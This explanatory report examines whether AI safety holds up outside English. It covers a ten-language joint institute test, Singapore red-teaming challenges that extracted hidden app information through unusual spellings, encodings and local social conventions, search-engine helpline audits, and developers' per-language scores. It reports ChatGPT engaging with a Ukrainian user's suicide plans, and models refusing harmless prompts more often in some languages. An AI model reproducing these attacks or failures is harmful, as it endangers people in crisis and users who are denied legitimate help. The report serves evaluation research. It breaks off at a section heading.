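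Most research teams use a cheaper method or a mixture of methods. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 papers from 2021 to 2025. It names eight that used only machine translation and ten that used test sets built by hand. Other teams had people check a sample of machine translations, collected posts from social media, or had a language model write prompts and then filtered them. The datasets cover 111 languages very unevenly. About 90% of the datasets include at least one of the best-resourced languages, and only 8% include any from the group with almost no digital text.

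### The joint exercise in ten languages

Singapore's AI safety institute led the joint exercise, with Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The testing took place in the months before February 2025, and the full report followed in mid-2025. The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

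The testers started with 699 prompts from three existing benchmarks: 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, 148 on privacy, and 251 classed in the report as jailbreaking. These 251 are prompt injections, which try to make a model ignore its earlier instructions and, for example, reveal a password it was told to keep secret. None of the five categories covers suicide or self-harm, so the results don't show how either model would respond to a person in crisis.

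People and translation programs produced more than 6,000 new prompts in the other nine languages, and native speakers checked them. The translators had to leave personal names, numerals and computer code unchanged, and to keep technical terms in English unless the language had an official equivalent. These rules made the versions more alike, but they also left English words in the middle of Farsi sentences, which is itself difficult for a model.

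Singapore then ran both models and had a third model judge every answer. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable or encourage harm. The judge also recorded whether each answer was a refusal. Speakers at the participating institutes reviewed the same answers, and their labels took precedence over the judge's.

The report calls the models A and B without revealing which is which. On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Model A scored above 80% in every language and Model B above 60%, and results in the other languages were within roughly 10 to 15% of those in English. Results in Mandarin and Japanese were also worse than in English, so the problem was not confined to low-resource languages.

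Both models did best on intellectual property in most languages and worst on prompt injection in all of them. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of the injections acceptably. Privacy was an exception to the usual pattern, with Model A scoring about 8 points lower in English than in its best other language and Model B about 14 points lower.

The national teams give more detailed comparisons for some languages:

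| Language | What the comparison covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| French | All categories | About 1 point from English overall, but 8 to 10 points worse on prompt injection and 6 to 8 points better on private information |
| Japanese | Prompt injection | Attacks succeeded 64% of the time (26% in English) against one model and 33% (23% in English) against the other |
| Korean | Prompt injection | 98 attacks succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English |
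| Farsi | Privacy, intellectual property and non-violent crime | 21 of 496 answers were acceptable in English but not in Farsi |
| Cantonese | Privacy and intellectual property | No clear difference from English |

Prompt injections make up over a third of the full set and seem to account for much of the gap. Without them, the French results were close to the English ones. On 49 questions from a Japanese privacy and safety benchmark, one model did slightly better in Japanese (92% acceptable, against 90% in English). An injection mostly tests whether a model can tell which instructions to follow, and the institutes made this harder than usual by putting the system's instructions and the attack in a single message. The overall gap is therefore a poor estimate of how much more often these models would help with a crime in another language.

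The Cantonese and Farsi teams translated only part of the set and left out the injections, so their results would look better than the others even if the models were equally safe in every language. For this reason, the report excludes some partly translated languages from its headline figures.

Most of the results are also based on one answer per prompt. The institutes repeated the test three times in English and twice in Japanese and found the results consistent enough, but did not repeat it in most of the other languages. Zhang and colleagues found that answers were less stable in low-resource languages, so consistent results in English and Japanese are weak evidence that results in Telugu or Swahili are reliable.

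### Where the judge and the speakers disagreed

The judge's labels differed from the speakers' by more than 5% in six of the ten languages.

| Language | Labels on which the judge and the speakers differed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay and Swahili | 5% or less |

These figures may not all measure the same thing. The French team reports that the judge and the speakers agreed on acceptability 97% of the time and disagreed on refusals in about 8% of cases, so the 8.3% may partly reflect disputes over what counts as a refusal.

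A low rate of disagreement can also hide a poor judge. The Japanese team published full counts for 400 prompts, excluding prompt injections:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the speakers found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, answers the judge also found unacceptable | 41 | 11 |
| Unacceptable answers according to the speakers | 20.3% | 7.5% |
| Unacceptable answers according to the judge | 10.3% | 2.8% |

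For the second model, the judge and the speakers disagreed about acceptability on fewer than 5% of the answers, but the judge missed 19 of the 30 unacceptable ones. Most answers were acceptable, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with the speakers more than 90% of the time. Across both models, the judge missed 59 of 111 unacceptable answers and never rejected one that the speakers accepted.

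An automatic judge can therefore make a language look safer than it is. It can also make a language look less safe, as ChatGPT did when it graded most of the non-English answers in *All Languages Matter*. In Swahili, the joint exercise's judge sometimes marked safe answers as unsafe. A developer can't correct for these errors with one adjustment for all languages and would have to measure them in each language.

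The judge and the human annotators disagreed most often over answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on another person's hair. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a caution, but the human annotator thought it helped the user run the test. The judge also missed refusals in Farsi unless they came at the start of the answer, and failed to recognise a Swahili reply that opened with "Sorry, I can't" as a refusal. One French answer declined to reveal a password but then mentioned it as something the password was not, and the judge counted the secret as safe.

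The speakers' labels are also imperfect. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another and sometimes changed their own labels on a second reading. Telugu and Farsi each had a single annotator. The institutes acknowledge in an earlier summary of the exercise, Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, that they had no detailed, standardised grading scheme. Annotators could also see the judge's verdict and the model's name, which may have pulled their labels towards the judge's. If so, the true rate of disagreement between judge and annotators is higher than the published rate.

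These problems are unlikely to explain most of the differences between languages. When an English answer and its counterpart got different labels, their content differed in over 80% of cases. In the rest, two annotators judged similar answers differently.

### What the speakers saw in the answers

Annotators working in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu all reported responses that gave a warning and then at least some harmful detail. The English and French annotators saw this too, so it isn't specific to languages with little training text. In Malay, a model would sometimes say it couldn't help and then do what the user had asked.

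The models often answered in the wrong language. Over 75% of one model's answers to Telugu prompts were in English, and the Japanese and Farsi teams saw the same problem in 62% and 35% of one model's answers. Neither model could reliably write Cantonese. One answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and most of the rest in Mandarin. The other mainly used Mandarin or a mixture of Mandarin and Cantonese. Malay answers sometimes drifted into Indonesian.

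Gibberish and invented content were more common in Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. Many Telugu answers got a "harmless" label only because they were irrelevant to the question, much like the incoherent answers in the Somali and Yoruba tests. The Telugu annotator thought the safest reply to most of the prompts would have been for the model to admit that it didn't understand the language, but the models very rarely did.

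Refusals also varied in tone. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a flat "no" and instead explain the law or suggest something legal. The annotators attribute this to politeness in those cultures. A grader like Faruna's, which searches for set phrases, would miss many of these refusals.

Some of the gentler answers were also weaker in substance. Asked about denying girls an education, a model strongly condemned the idea in English, but in Farsi it only remarked that girls could benefit from schooling. When a user described a neighbour who was making unlicensed firearms, the English answer was to avoid the neighbour and tell the authorities, while the Farsi answer included advice to speak to the neighbour directly. The judge passed the Farsi answer, so an English-speaking developer looking only at the score would have missed the difference.

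### Singapore's red-teaming challenges

The joint exercise used fixed lists of prompts, whereas participants in red-teaming decide what to ask. For its 2024 challenge, IMDA invited 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. They looked for stereotypes about gender, region, ethnicity, religion and wealth in four models: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23 8B and SEA-LION, a model built for Southeast Asian languages. The specialists from each country tested three of the four without knowing the models' names.

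Before the event, the participants held workshops to decide which stereotypes mattered most in each country. The Indian group chose caste, for example, and the South Korean group chose physical appearance. IMDA told everyone to write as ordinary users would, without hacking tricks. Participants flagged answers they thought were biased and gave a reason, and trained annotators then accepted or rejected each flag.

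| Language of the test | Flagged answers | Accepted as biased | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| Regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |

IMDA reads the difference as a sign that safeguards are weaker in the regional languages, but warns that participants' language skills affected it. A more basic problem is that the percentages are shares of the answers participants chose to flag, so they don't show how often the models gave biased answers. IMDA's staff scored the English answers and annotators from each country scored the regional ones, so some or all of the 18-point difference could come from stricter scoring in English.

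The challenge is much better evidence that ordinary questions can bring out stereotypes. Participants found 1,335 in half a day, 86% of them with a single prompt. The 86% figure makes the method look more effective than it was, because a success earned three points if it took one prompt but only one point if it took three. Another 308 people took part online in December 2024, and annotators accepted 1,887 of their 3,104 flagged answers.

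IMDA held a second challenge in January 2026, with more than 80 participants from 14 countries. This time they tried to make seven simulated apps give up hidden information, first trained in the techniques and then given three hours for the English and regional versions. The apps ran on Gemma 3 27B or a version of SEA-LION based on Gemma. IMDA (2026) reports the share of attempts that succeeded, by type of technique:

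| Technique | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting gaps in how the app understands a language or dialect | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Using unusual spellings, characters or encodings | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Using politeness, authority or local social conventions | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Presenting the request as a legitimate task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

The apps were much weaker in regional languages than in English against unusual spellings and somewhat weaker against a second technique. There was almost no difference for a third, and the apps did worse in English on social conventions. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) describes the apps as far more secure in English, but only the result for unusual spellings clearly supports this.

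Even that result is less certain than it looks. Both halves used the same seven tasks, so someone who solved one in English could reuse the idea in Khmer, or vice versa. Participants also chose their own attacks and differed in skill. IMDA highlights a Khmer prompt that worked on the first try, while its English equivalent took 58 attempts. But the same Khmer prompt failed against an app that differed only in its hidden text, so one success is weak evidence about Khmer in general.

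The participants also reported two patterns that a translated benchmark, which is usually in formal language, would probably have missed. The Singaporean team found that colloquial Malay worked better than formal Malay translated from English. Vietnamese participants solved the easy tasks within 30 minutes using weaknesses they had spotted in Vietnamese, but the same approach did not work as well on apps in other languages.

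### Shared harms and local ones

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, collected prompts from native speakers that other researchers can reuse. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write roughly 900 harmful prompts in each language. The writers translated their prompts into English, named the type of harm, and marked it as "global" or "local". People almost anywhere would recognise a global harm, but they would need to know a place or its history to recognise a local one. An example of a local harm is prejudice against the Badjao, an indigenous people in the Philippines whom the school system has long left out.

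About a third of the 7,419 prompts are labelled local. The share ranges from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino, but this difference may be due more to the people who wrote the prompts than to the two languages, because the writers chose their own examples and applied the labels themselves.

As with RefusEU, prompts written separately in each language may differ in how extreme they are. Aakanksha and colleagues therefore made a second test set by translating the English prompts into the other languages. They used the translated set to compare languages and the original prompts to compare global with local harms, a sensible division that few of the other studies make. They also trained models on data derived from these prompts to see whether the models became safer.

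The Hindi writers used Latin letters, as many people do when they type Hindi. The researchers converted the prompts to Hindi's usual script before using them, so their tests don't show how a model handles Hindi typed in Latin letters.

KBTG, the technology arm of the Thai bank Kasikornbank, tested an internal chatbot meant only to explain staff benefits. Its testers used Thai, Thai in Latin letters, English, and a mixture of Thai and English. When one of them asked in Thai about the stock market, the chatbot named particular shares in what could pass for investment advice, according to GovInsider. GovInsider doesn't report how the chatbot answered the same question in English.

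### What institutions ask for

In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, which gives advice on testing in more languages. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and serious hacking. It does not cover conversations about suicide or self-harm, although much of the advice would suit them.

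The Forum wants native speakers to do the adversarial testing, and experts who also speak the language to help design and grade it. It advises developers to check an LLM judge separately in each language before relying on it. It says they should break down results by language, dialect, type of harm and how much the graders disagreed, rather than report only a single overall score. It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because it is unclear whether failures outside English come from the model or from the classifiers around it.

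No developer can do all this in thousands of languages. The Forum suggests full testing for a group of priority languages, basic testing for a second group, and a minimum standard for the rest. It recommends testing for deliberate attacks in more languages, since an attacker can pick any language that works, however few people speak it.

Testing dangerous topics is harder because the tester needs to know both the language and a subject such as virology, and few people do. The Forum also wants the prompts kept private, because they could contain dangerous information and could end up in models' training data if published. It proposes that developers publish their methods and overall results instead. Outsiders could then see a score for Hindi but couldn't check whether the Hindi prompts made sense.

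The Forum's advice on culture differs slightly from Singapore's. The Forum recommends testing language and culture both separately and together, since a model might pass a language test and still fail when a request depends on local customs. IMDA's *Redefining AI safety* (2026) relays a professor's recommendation to test cultural acceptability in a familiar language first, then performance in other languages. Testing in stages makes it easier to find the cause of a failure, but a developer who did only that would miss failures that appear only when language and culture combine, as with the Thai idiom.

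Governments and companies had already addressed the subject in the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the signatories recognised a need to improve models' abilities in more languages and to develop tests for under-represented languages and cultures.

It isn't clear that either document has led to a published test. The Forum's brief contains no results of its own, and the joint exercise and 2024 Singapore challenge it uses as examples both took place before the New Delhi commitments. The brief also mentions AILuminate, a public benchmark that covers English, French and Chinese, with Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese planned. Some developers publish their own multilingual safety scores. The brief doesn't link the benchmark or these scores to the commitments.

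## Audits of public services and one documented case

Audits of public services cover the finished product, including its helpline boxes, pop-ups and information about the user's location. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out, researchers used such an audit to measure a language gap in the crisis help offered by Google's search engine.

### Google's helpline box

Since 2010, Google has shown a box with a local helpline above the results of some searches about suicide, but it doesn't publish the rules that trigger the box. In *Equal access to online information?*, Scherr, Haim and Arendt (2019) tested when the box appears, using programs that typed searches into Google as a person would. They ran the programs on Amazon servers in 11 countries so that Google would treat each search as local. One list of search terms suggested that the person might be planning suicide, and another suggested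 that they wanted help. The box never appeared for a third list, which had nothing to do with suicide.

Scherr, Arendt and Haim repeated their test in March and April 2021. For *Algorithms without frontiers?*, they ran 1,607,145 searches in 17 countries and 16 languages. The figures below are the share of searches that brought up the box in places where they compared two or more languages.

| Place and language | Planning, 2017 | Seeking help, 2017 | Planning, 2021 | Seeking help, 2021 |
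|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, English | 91% | 57% | 100% | 68% |
| India, Hindi | 10% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| India, Telugu | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Singapore, English | 92% | 47% | 100% | 69% |
| Singapore, Mandarin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hong Kong, English | – | – | 92% | 32% |
| Hong Kong, Cantonese and Mandarin | – | – | 0% | 0% |
| United States, English | – | – | 100% | 68% |
| United States, Spanish | – | – | 94% | 25% |
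| Canada, English | – | – | 100% | 69% |
| Canada, French | – | – | 99% | 62% |

Within each country, the searches differed only in language, so location can't explain the gaps. In Canada, French speakers saw the box almost as often as English speakers, so a gap isn't inevitable.

From 2017 to 2021, the rate for planning searches in the local language rose from 22% to about 90% in Germany, from 36% to 92% in Japan and from 20% to 92% in South Korea. In Brazil, it rose only from 20% to about 27%. In Italy, which the researchers first tested in 2021, it was 17%.

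Scherr and colleagues found that the rate for planning searches in India fell by 2 points in their comparison between countries, and they conclude from this that the gap there widened. But in their comparison of languages within India, the Hindi rate rose from 10% to 13%. The safest reading is that little changed for Hindi speakers in four years.

The number of searches makes these rates look more precise than they are. The original lists had only 10 to 20 terms each, and the programs repeated them thousands of times. The repetition shows very reliably whether a particular term triggers the box, but a rate of 13% probably means that only a few of the Hindi terms did. The lists were also not perfectly matched, because the translators could add local expressions. If those didn't trigger the box, the Hindi rate would look a little worse than it should. The added expressions can't explain the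 zeros in Telugu and Mandarin, since the translated terms failed too.

For English help-seeking searches in India, the rate also fell from 68% in mid-March 2021 to 36% about two weeks later. Singapore and Canada had similar drops but the United States did not, and Scherr and colleagues don't explain why. On the later figures, the rate in India would be lower than in 2017, so the improvement in that column is doubtful.

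The effect of a missing box is also uncertain. Google reported a 9% rise in calls to the American helpline after it introduced the box, and there is little other evidence. Still, showing a helpline to someone who doesn't need it does very little harm.

These figures are more than five years old. In March 2023, Google announced a partnership to add helplines in more languages and countries (*Connecting Millions More People with Helplines with ThroughLine New Zealand*), and it now describes the feature as available in dozens of both. Hindi and Telugu speakers may therefore see the box much more often now.

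### English and Spanish searches in the United States

In *How Search Engines Handle Suicide Queries*, Borge, Cosgrove and colleagues ran ten queries in English and Spanish on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo in March 2021. For the Spanish queries, they set each search engine's language to Spanish to imitate someone in the United States who prefers Spanish. The search engines showed helpline information for 53% of the English queries and 13% of the Spanish ones.

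With ten queries on each of three search engines, the counts are 16 of 30 searches against 4 of 30. The gap is too large to be chance, but its size is only a rough estimate.

Google showed a helpline for at most 4 of the 10 Spanish queries, yet in the same month Scherr's team saw the helpline box for 94% of their Spanish planning searches in the United States. The choice of queries probably explains most of this difference. Borge's team included queries from people who later went to hospital for suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and these tend to be less predictable than queries a researcher would list. One such query expressed hopelessness without mentioning suicide, and none of the three search engines offered a helpline for it in either language.

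The share of results that encouraged suicide or discussed methods was 18 percentage points lower in Spanish than in English on Bing and 15 points lower on DuckDuckGo, with no real difference on Google. Borge and colleagues suspect that fewer such pages existed in Spanish. However, the relevant Spanish pages were less likely to include any help message.

For *Suicide prevention content in multiple languages on major platforms*, staff at the Stanford Internet Observatory tried three phrases in nine languages on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Google showed a help message for the Spanish word for suicide when the country was set to Spain, but not when it was set to Mexico, Argentina or the United States. Yet according to the paper, the American helpline already took calls in Spanish, and in more than 150 other languages through interpreters.

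The Observatory found no help messages in Arabic and the next fewest in Russian. It was cautious about the Arabic result because the language varies so much between countries that the Observatory's terms may have been the wrong ones in some of them.

### Mental-health apps and companion chatbots

In February 2025 the Dutch data protection authority reported on its audit of nine popular chatbot apps that offer friendship or therapy. It found that the apps gave worse answers in Dutch than in English and rarely told users in a crisis to seek professional help, according to Dutch News' *Companion, therapy chatbots can be "addictive and damaging"* (2025). IO+ reports that the authority didn't name the apps and blamed their shortcomings partly on models trained mainly on English text.

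This is some of the most direct evidence of a language gap in apps that people use. But the news reports give no rates for either language, so the size of the gap is unknown. It's also unclear whether the apps referred people to professional help more often in English.

In a larger study of emergency referrals the same year, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski of Wroclaw Medical University in Poland tested 24 mental-health apps and five general chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini. They sent each one a series of increasingly worrying messages based on a standard scale for assessing suicide risk. None responded adequately. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) reports that the researchers rated 15 as marginal and 14 as inadequate. One chatbot interpreted an ambiguous statement of intent as healthy determination and congratulated the user.

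Of the 29 apps, 23 suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave phone numbers for another country. Most of the numbers were American, according to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*. Even when the researchers told the apps where the user was, only just over half gave the right number.

The study shows that a user in Poland could easily get a number that doesn't work there. It didn't compare languages, so it doesn't show whether someone writing in Polish would fare worse than someone writing in English.

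### A request for a helpline, sent from London

The Verge, a technology news site, ran a simpler test in December 2025. For *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, Hart, who was in London, told several chatbots in plain English that he was having thoughts of hurting himself and asked for a helpline number.

| Chatbot | First response |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Gemini | British helplines |
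| Claude, Character.AI and DeepSeek | American helplines, in some cases with a few international numbers or a question about location |
| Grok | Declined to talk about it, but named an international association that lists helplines |
| Meta AI | Declined, with no helpline |
| Replika | Ignored the message and talked about its own name |
| Earkick and Therachat (mental-health apps) | American helplines only |
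| Ash (mental-health app) | The American 988 line |

Hart also used a VPN to appear to be in another country, and ChatGPT and Gemini then gave suitable numbers for that country. Meta blamed a technical fault and fixed it. When Hart tried Ash again several weeks later, the chatbot still recommended the American line, but a pop-up now offered the correct British lines.

Several of the others gave good answers once Hart told them he was in the UK, but people in distress may not get as far as giving their location. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told Hart that an unsuitable referral could leave someone feeling more hopeless than before they asked.

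Hart's test was small, with little more than one attempt per chatbot, and the products have changed since. It is useful here mainly because he wrote in English and most of the chatbots still failed, so weakness in another language can't explain the wrong numbers.

### Location errors and language errors

A service makes a location error when its help is useless where the user is, and a language error when its help gets worse because of the language the user writes in. The American numbers Hart received were location errors. So was the missing box in South Africa, where Google never showed it in 2021 for searches in English or Afrikaans. The missing box for Telugu searches in India was a language error, because people searching in English from the same place saw it.

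An outsider often can't tell whether an error comes from the user's location or language. Google limits its helpline box by location, offering it only where it has a partner organisation. According to Ecosia's *Crisis Support*, the search engine's helpline box depends on both the country and the language in the user's settings, so either one could keep it from appearing.

Futurism found that Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, often gave incorrect helpline numbers when testers wrote as someone threatening suicide. These wrong referrals fit neither kind of error described above.

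To separate the two kinds, a tester would have to change the language and the location independently. For example, they could send the same message from Warsaw in English and in Polish, and then do the same from London. Here is how they might read the results from Warsaw:

| Reply to the English message | Reply to the Polish message | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| American number | American number | The chatbot ignores location |
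| Polish number | American number or none | A language error |
| American number | Polish number | The chatbot guesses the country from the language |

Writing in another language could sometimes help, as the last row illustrates. A chatbot with no location data can reasonably guess that someone writing in Polish is in Poland, but it can infer almost nothing about a user's location from English. Guessing from language is much less reliable for Spanish, Arabic or Russian, which people speak in many countries, and it fails for migrants.

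Scherr's and Borge's teams each kept the location fixed and changed the language, but they tested search engines. Neither Hart nor the Wroclaw team made this comparison for chatbots. *The Goldilocks Zone*, a later study, could have made it, because it started from Borge's ten queries, which already existed in Spanish. But it put only the English versions to five AI tools, including ChatGPT and Gemini.

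A helpline also has to operate in the caller's language. India's national mental-health line operates in 20 languages. A psychologist at one of its centres told South First that some callers had talked to ChatGPT for hours before it suggested the number. These calls suggest that ChatGPT's referrals can work outside the United States. However, a helpline receives calls only from people who got the right number and chose to use it, and the psychologist didn't say which languages these callers had used with ChatGPT.

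### A conversation in Russian

The best-documented failure in a language other than English involves a young Ukrainian woman called Viktoria. The BBC's *I wanted ChatGPT to help me*, published in November 2025, draws on transcripts of her conversations. She moved to Poland with her mother at 17, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. By summer 2025 she was talking to ChatGPT in Russian for up to six hours a day. Her mental health worsened, she spent time in hospital and she lost her job. In July she began to discuss suicide with the chatbot.

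ChatGPT engaged with Viktoria's plans when it should have declined, and told her it would stay with her whatever she chose. In the exchanges the BBC reviewed, it did not give her emergency contacts, recommend professional help or suggest that she talk to her mother. Viktoria did not act on what it told her. She showed the messages to her mother and agreed to see a psychiatrist, and she says her health has improved.

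OpenAI's support staff told her mother that the messages were "absolutely unacceptable" and broke the company's safety standards. They promised an urgent review, but four months after the complaint the family had still not heard the findings. OpenAI told the BBC that the messages were "heartbreaking" and came from an earlier version of ChatGPT. It said that in October it had improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress and expanded its referrals to professional help.

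ChatGPT should have directed her to help and didn't. The use of Russian may have contributed, but this can't be determined from the transcripts alone, and nobody has published a test of the same messages in English on the same version of ChatGPT.

Families allege that similar failures have happened in English. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine, a Californian couple, sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denies responsibility, according to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*. The BBC also describes a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who confided in Character.AI's chatbots before she died. Her family is suing the company. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports another American death.

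Other causes are possible in Viktoria's case. She had talked to ChatGPT for months and liked its friendly, informal manner, among other things, so it may have kept that style when it should have changed it. Chatbots are also inconsistent in general about offering crisis resources. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites research in which they sometimes offered help in low-risk situations and failed to offer it in more obvious high-risk ones.

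In the transcripts, ChatGPT sometimes wrote in Russian that it must not describe methods of suicide. Its safety training had therefore probably carried over into Russian to some extent, though not reliably. The same thing could happen in English, so these statements don't rule out a language gap.

ChatGPT gave her no helpline number, so the transcripts don't show which country's helpline it would have offered. If it had guessed her country from her language, it might have offered a Russian helpline to a Ukrainian refugee in Poland. A Polish helpline would have been in the right country, but she might have struggled to explain herself in Polish.

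Counting reported cases wouldn't answer the question either. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal thoughts in conversations with ChatGPT. With that many people, some serious failures are likely in every widely used language, even if the failure rate is the same in all of them. Most of the cases in the English-language press will be in English. Comparing the rates would require knowing how many such conversations take place in each language and checking a sample of the replies. OpenAI has the conversations and could do this. It could also translate Viktoria's messages into English and run them through the version of ChatGPT she used, if it has kept a copy.

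## What developers report about their own models

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, a report on the tests it ran before release. It gives separate safety scores for seven languages in two of its 2026 cards. No model's scores differ by more than about 1.5 percentage points between its best and worst languages, far less than many of the gaps outside researchers have found.

### Seven languages with similar scores

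Anthropic tests its models with the same prompts in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It added Hindi in time for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The main set has 6,000 handwritten prompts, including both harmful requests and legitimate questions, on subjects such as weapons, trafficking and self-harm.

Anthropic reports how often each model's answers to the harmful prompts were harmless. Subtracting those figures from 100 gives the unsafe-response rates:

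| Model and card | English | Arabic | Chinese | French | Hindi | Korean | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (February) | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 (February) | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 (February) | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Opus 4.6 (February) | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
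| Opus 4.6 (April) | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (April) | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Mythos Preview (April) | 2.4% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Anthropic gives a margin of error only for the seven languages combined, which is ±0.12 points for Mythos Preview. If each language accounts for a seventh of the answers, its margin would be about 2.6 times as wide, or roughly 0.3 points. Chance could then explain the differences between languages for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's description of them as "minimal" is fair.

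Some of the other differences are probably real, though small. Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful answers about twice as often in Korean as in English. Opus 4.6 did worst in English in both cards, and in April its rate in English was nearly twice its rate in French, its next-worst language.

It isn't clear why English came last for Opus 4.6. The model may be more cautious in other languages, or the grading may detect harmful details more reliably in English. In the joint government test, for example, the automatic judge missed about half of the unacceptable Japanese answers.

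The results for harmless prompts partly support the first explanation. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 refused 0.4% of them in English but 1.1% in both Arabic and Hindi. Opus 4.5 was about seven times as likely to refuse harmless prompts in Hindi as in English, although it still answered more than 98% of those in Hindi. But extra caution can't explain the Russian results, because Opus 4.6 gave fewer harmful answers in Russian than in English without refusing more harmless prompts. Mythos Preview refused fewer than 0.1% of the harmless prompts in every language.

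### Harder tests, only in English

The main test set may be too easy to reveal much. In February Anthropic called it "nearly saturated", meaning recent models get almost everything right. Anthropic therefore generated 140,000 harder prompts automatically. The purpose of the harmful ones is harder to spot, and the harmless ones include long explanations that can look suspicious.

The new harmful prompts were no harder for Opus 4.6, which answered 99.2% of them harmlessly. Sonnet 4.5, an older model, refused 8.5% of the new harmless prompts, compared with 0.04% of the ordinary harmless prompts in English. Anthropic traced the increase to the model treating a detailed explanation as a possible attempt to deceive it.

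Anthropic ran these prompts only in English, then ran a smaller set in April, also only in English, so the results don't show whether Sonnet 4.5 is even more likely to treat a long explanation as suspicious in Hindi or Arabic. The easier prompts would be of little use in detecting this, since they barely revealed the problem in English.

### One score for all seven languages

For Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic still tested all seven languages but published only combined rates. The figures below come from Anthropic's Fable 5.1 *System Card* (2026). A newer version followed in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

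| Model | Harmful answers, API | Harmful answers, Claude.ai | Harmless prompts refused, API | Harmless prompts refused, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 0.6% |

The API is the programming interface that other companies use to build on the model. In those columns, the model receives only the user's message. On Claude.ai, it also receives a system prompt, which contains instructions that Anthropic adds to every conversation.

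A combined rate can hide much worse results in one language. If each language counts equally, Fable 5.1's published average of 5.3% harmful answers could come from a rate of 3% in six languages and about 19% in the seventh. Nothing suggests that this happened, and the earlier cards make it unlikely, but the published average doesn't rule it out.

Anthropic's results by subject show that a low average can hide a weakness on one topic. In April, Mythos Preview gave harmful answers to only about 2% of all the harmful prompts. But Anthropic found that the model's answers about illegal drugs were inappropriate more than a quarter of the time, which readers know only because the company chose to report it.

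Combined rates also make it hard to track a language's results over time, because Anthropic keeps changing the test. Fable 5's rate of harmful answers on Claude.ai was 1.5% in Anthropic's July card and 0.5% in the September card, although the model was the same. Anthropic attributes such changes to routine test updates. This one-point drop is larger than most of the differences between languages in the earlier cards, so languages can only be compared safely within a single card.

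Claude.ai's system prompt cut Fable 5.1's rate of harmful answers by about 90%. Anthropic does not break down this reduction by language. Outside researchers generally test models without this system prompt, so their results may understate Claude.ai's safety. The results are more relevant to apps that other companies build on the API, unless those companies add similar instructions.

Many of Fable 5.1's failures on the API were partial. Anthropic describes the model declining a request about drugs and then giving closely related practical details. Anthropic grades such answers as harmful even when they discourage drug use. Native speakers in the joint government test saw a similar pattern.

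OpenAI says its production benchmarks, one of its sets of safety tests, cover several languages. A single score across those languages would have the same limitation as Anthropic's combined rates. OpenAI has also released an open guard model, but it checked the model's multilingual ability with a general-knowledge test rather than by having it classify harmful messages. A model could do well on history questions in Hindi and still miss a veiled threat or an indirect mention of suicide in the same language.

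### Suicide and self-harm

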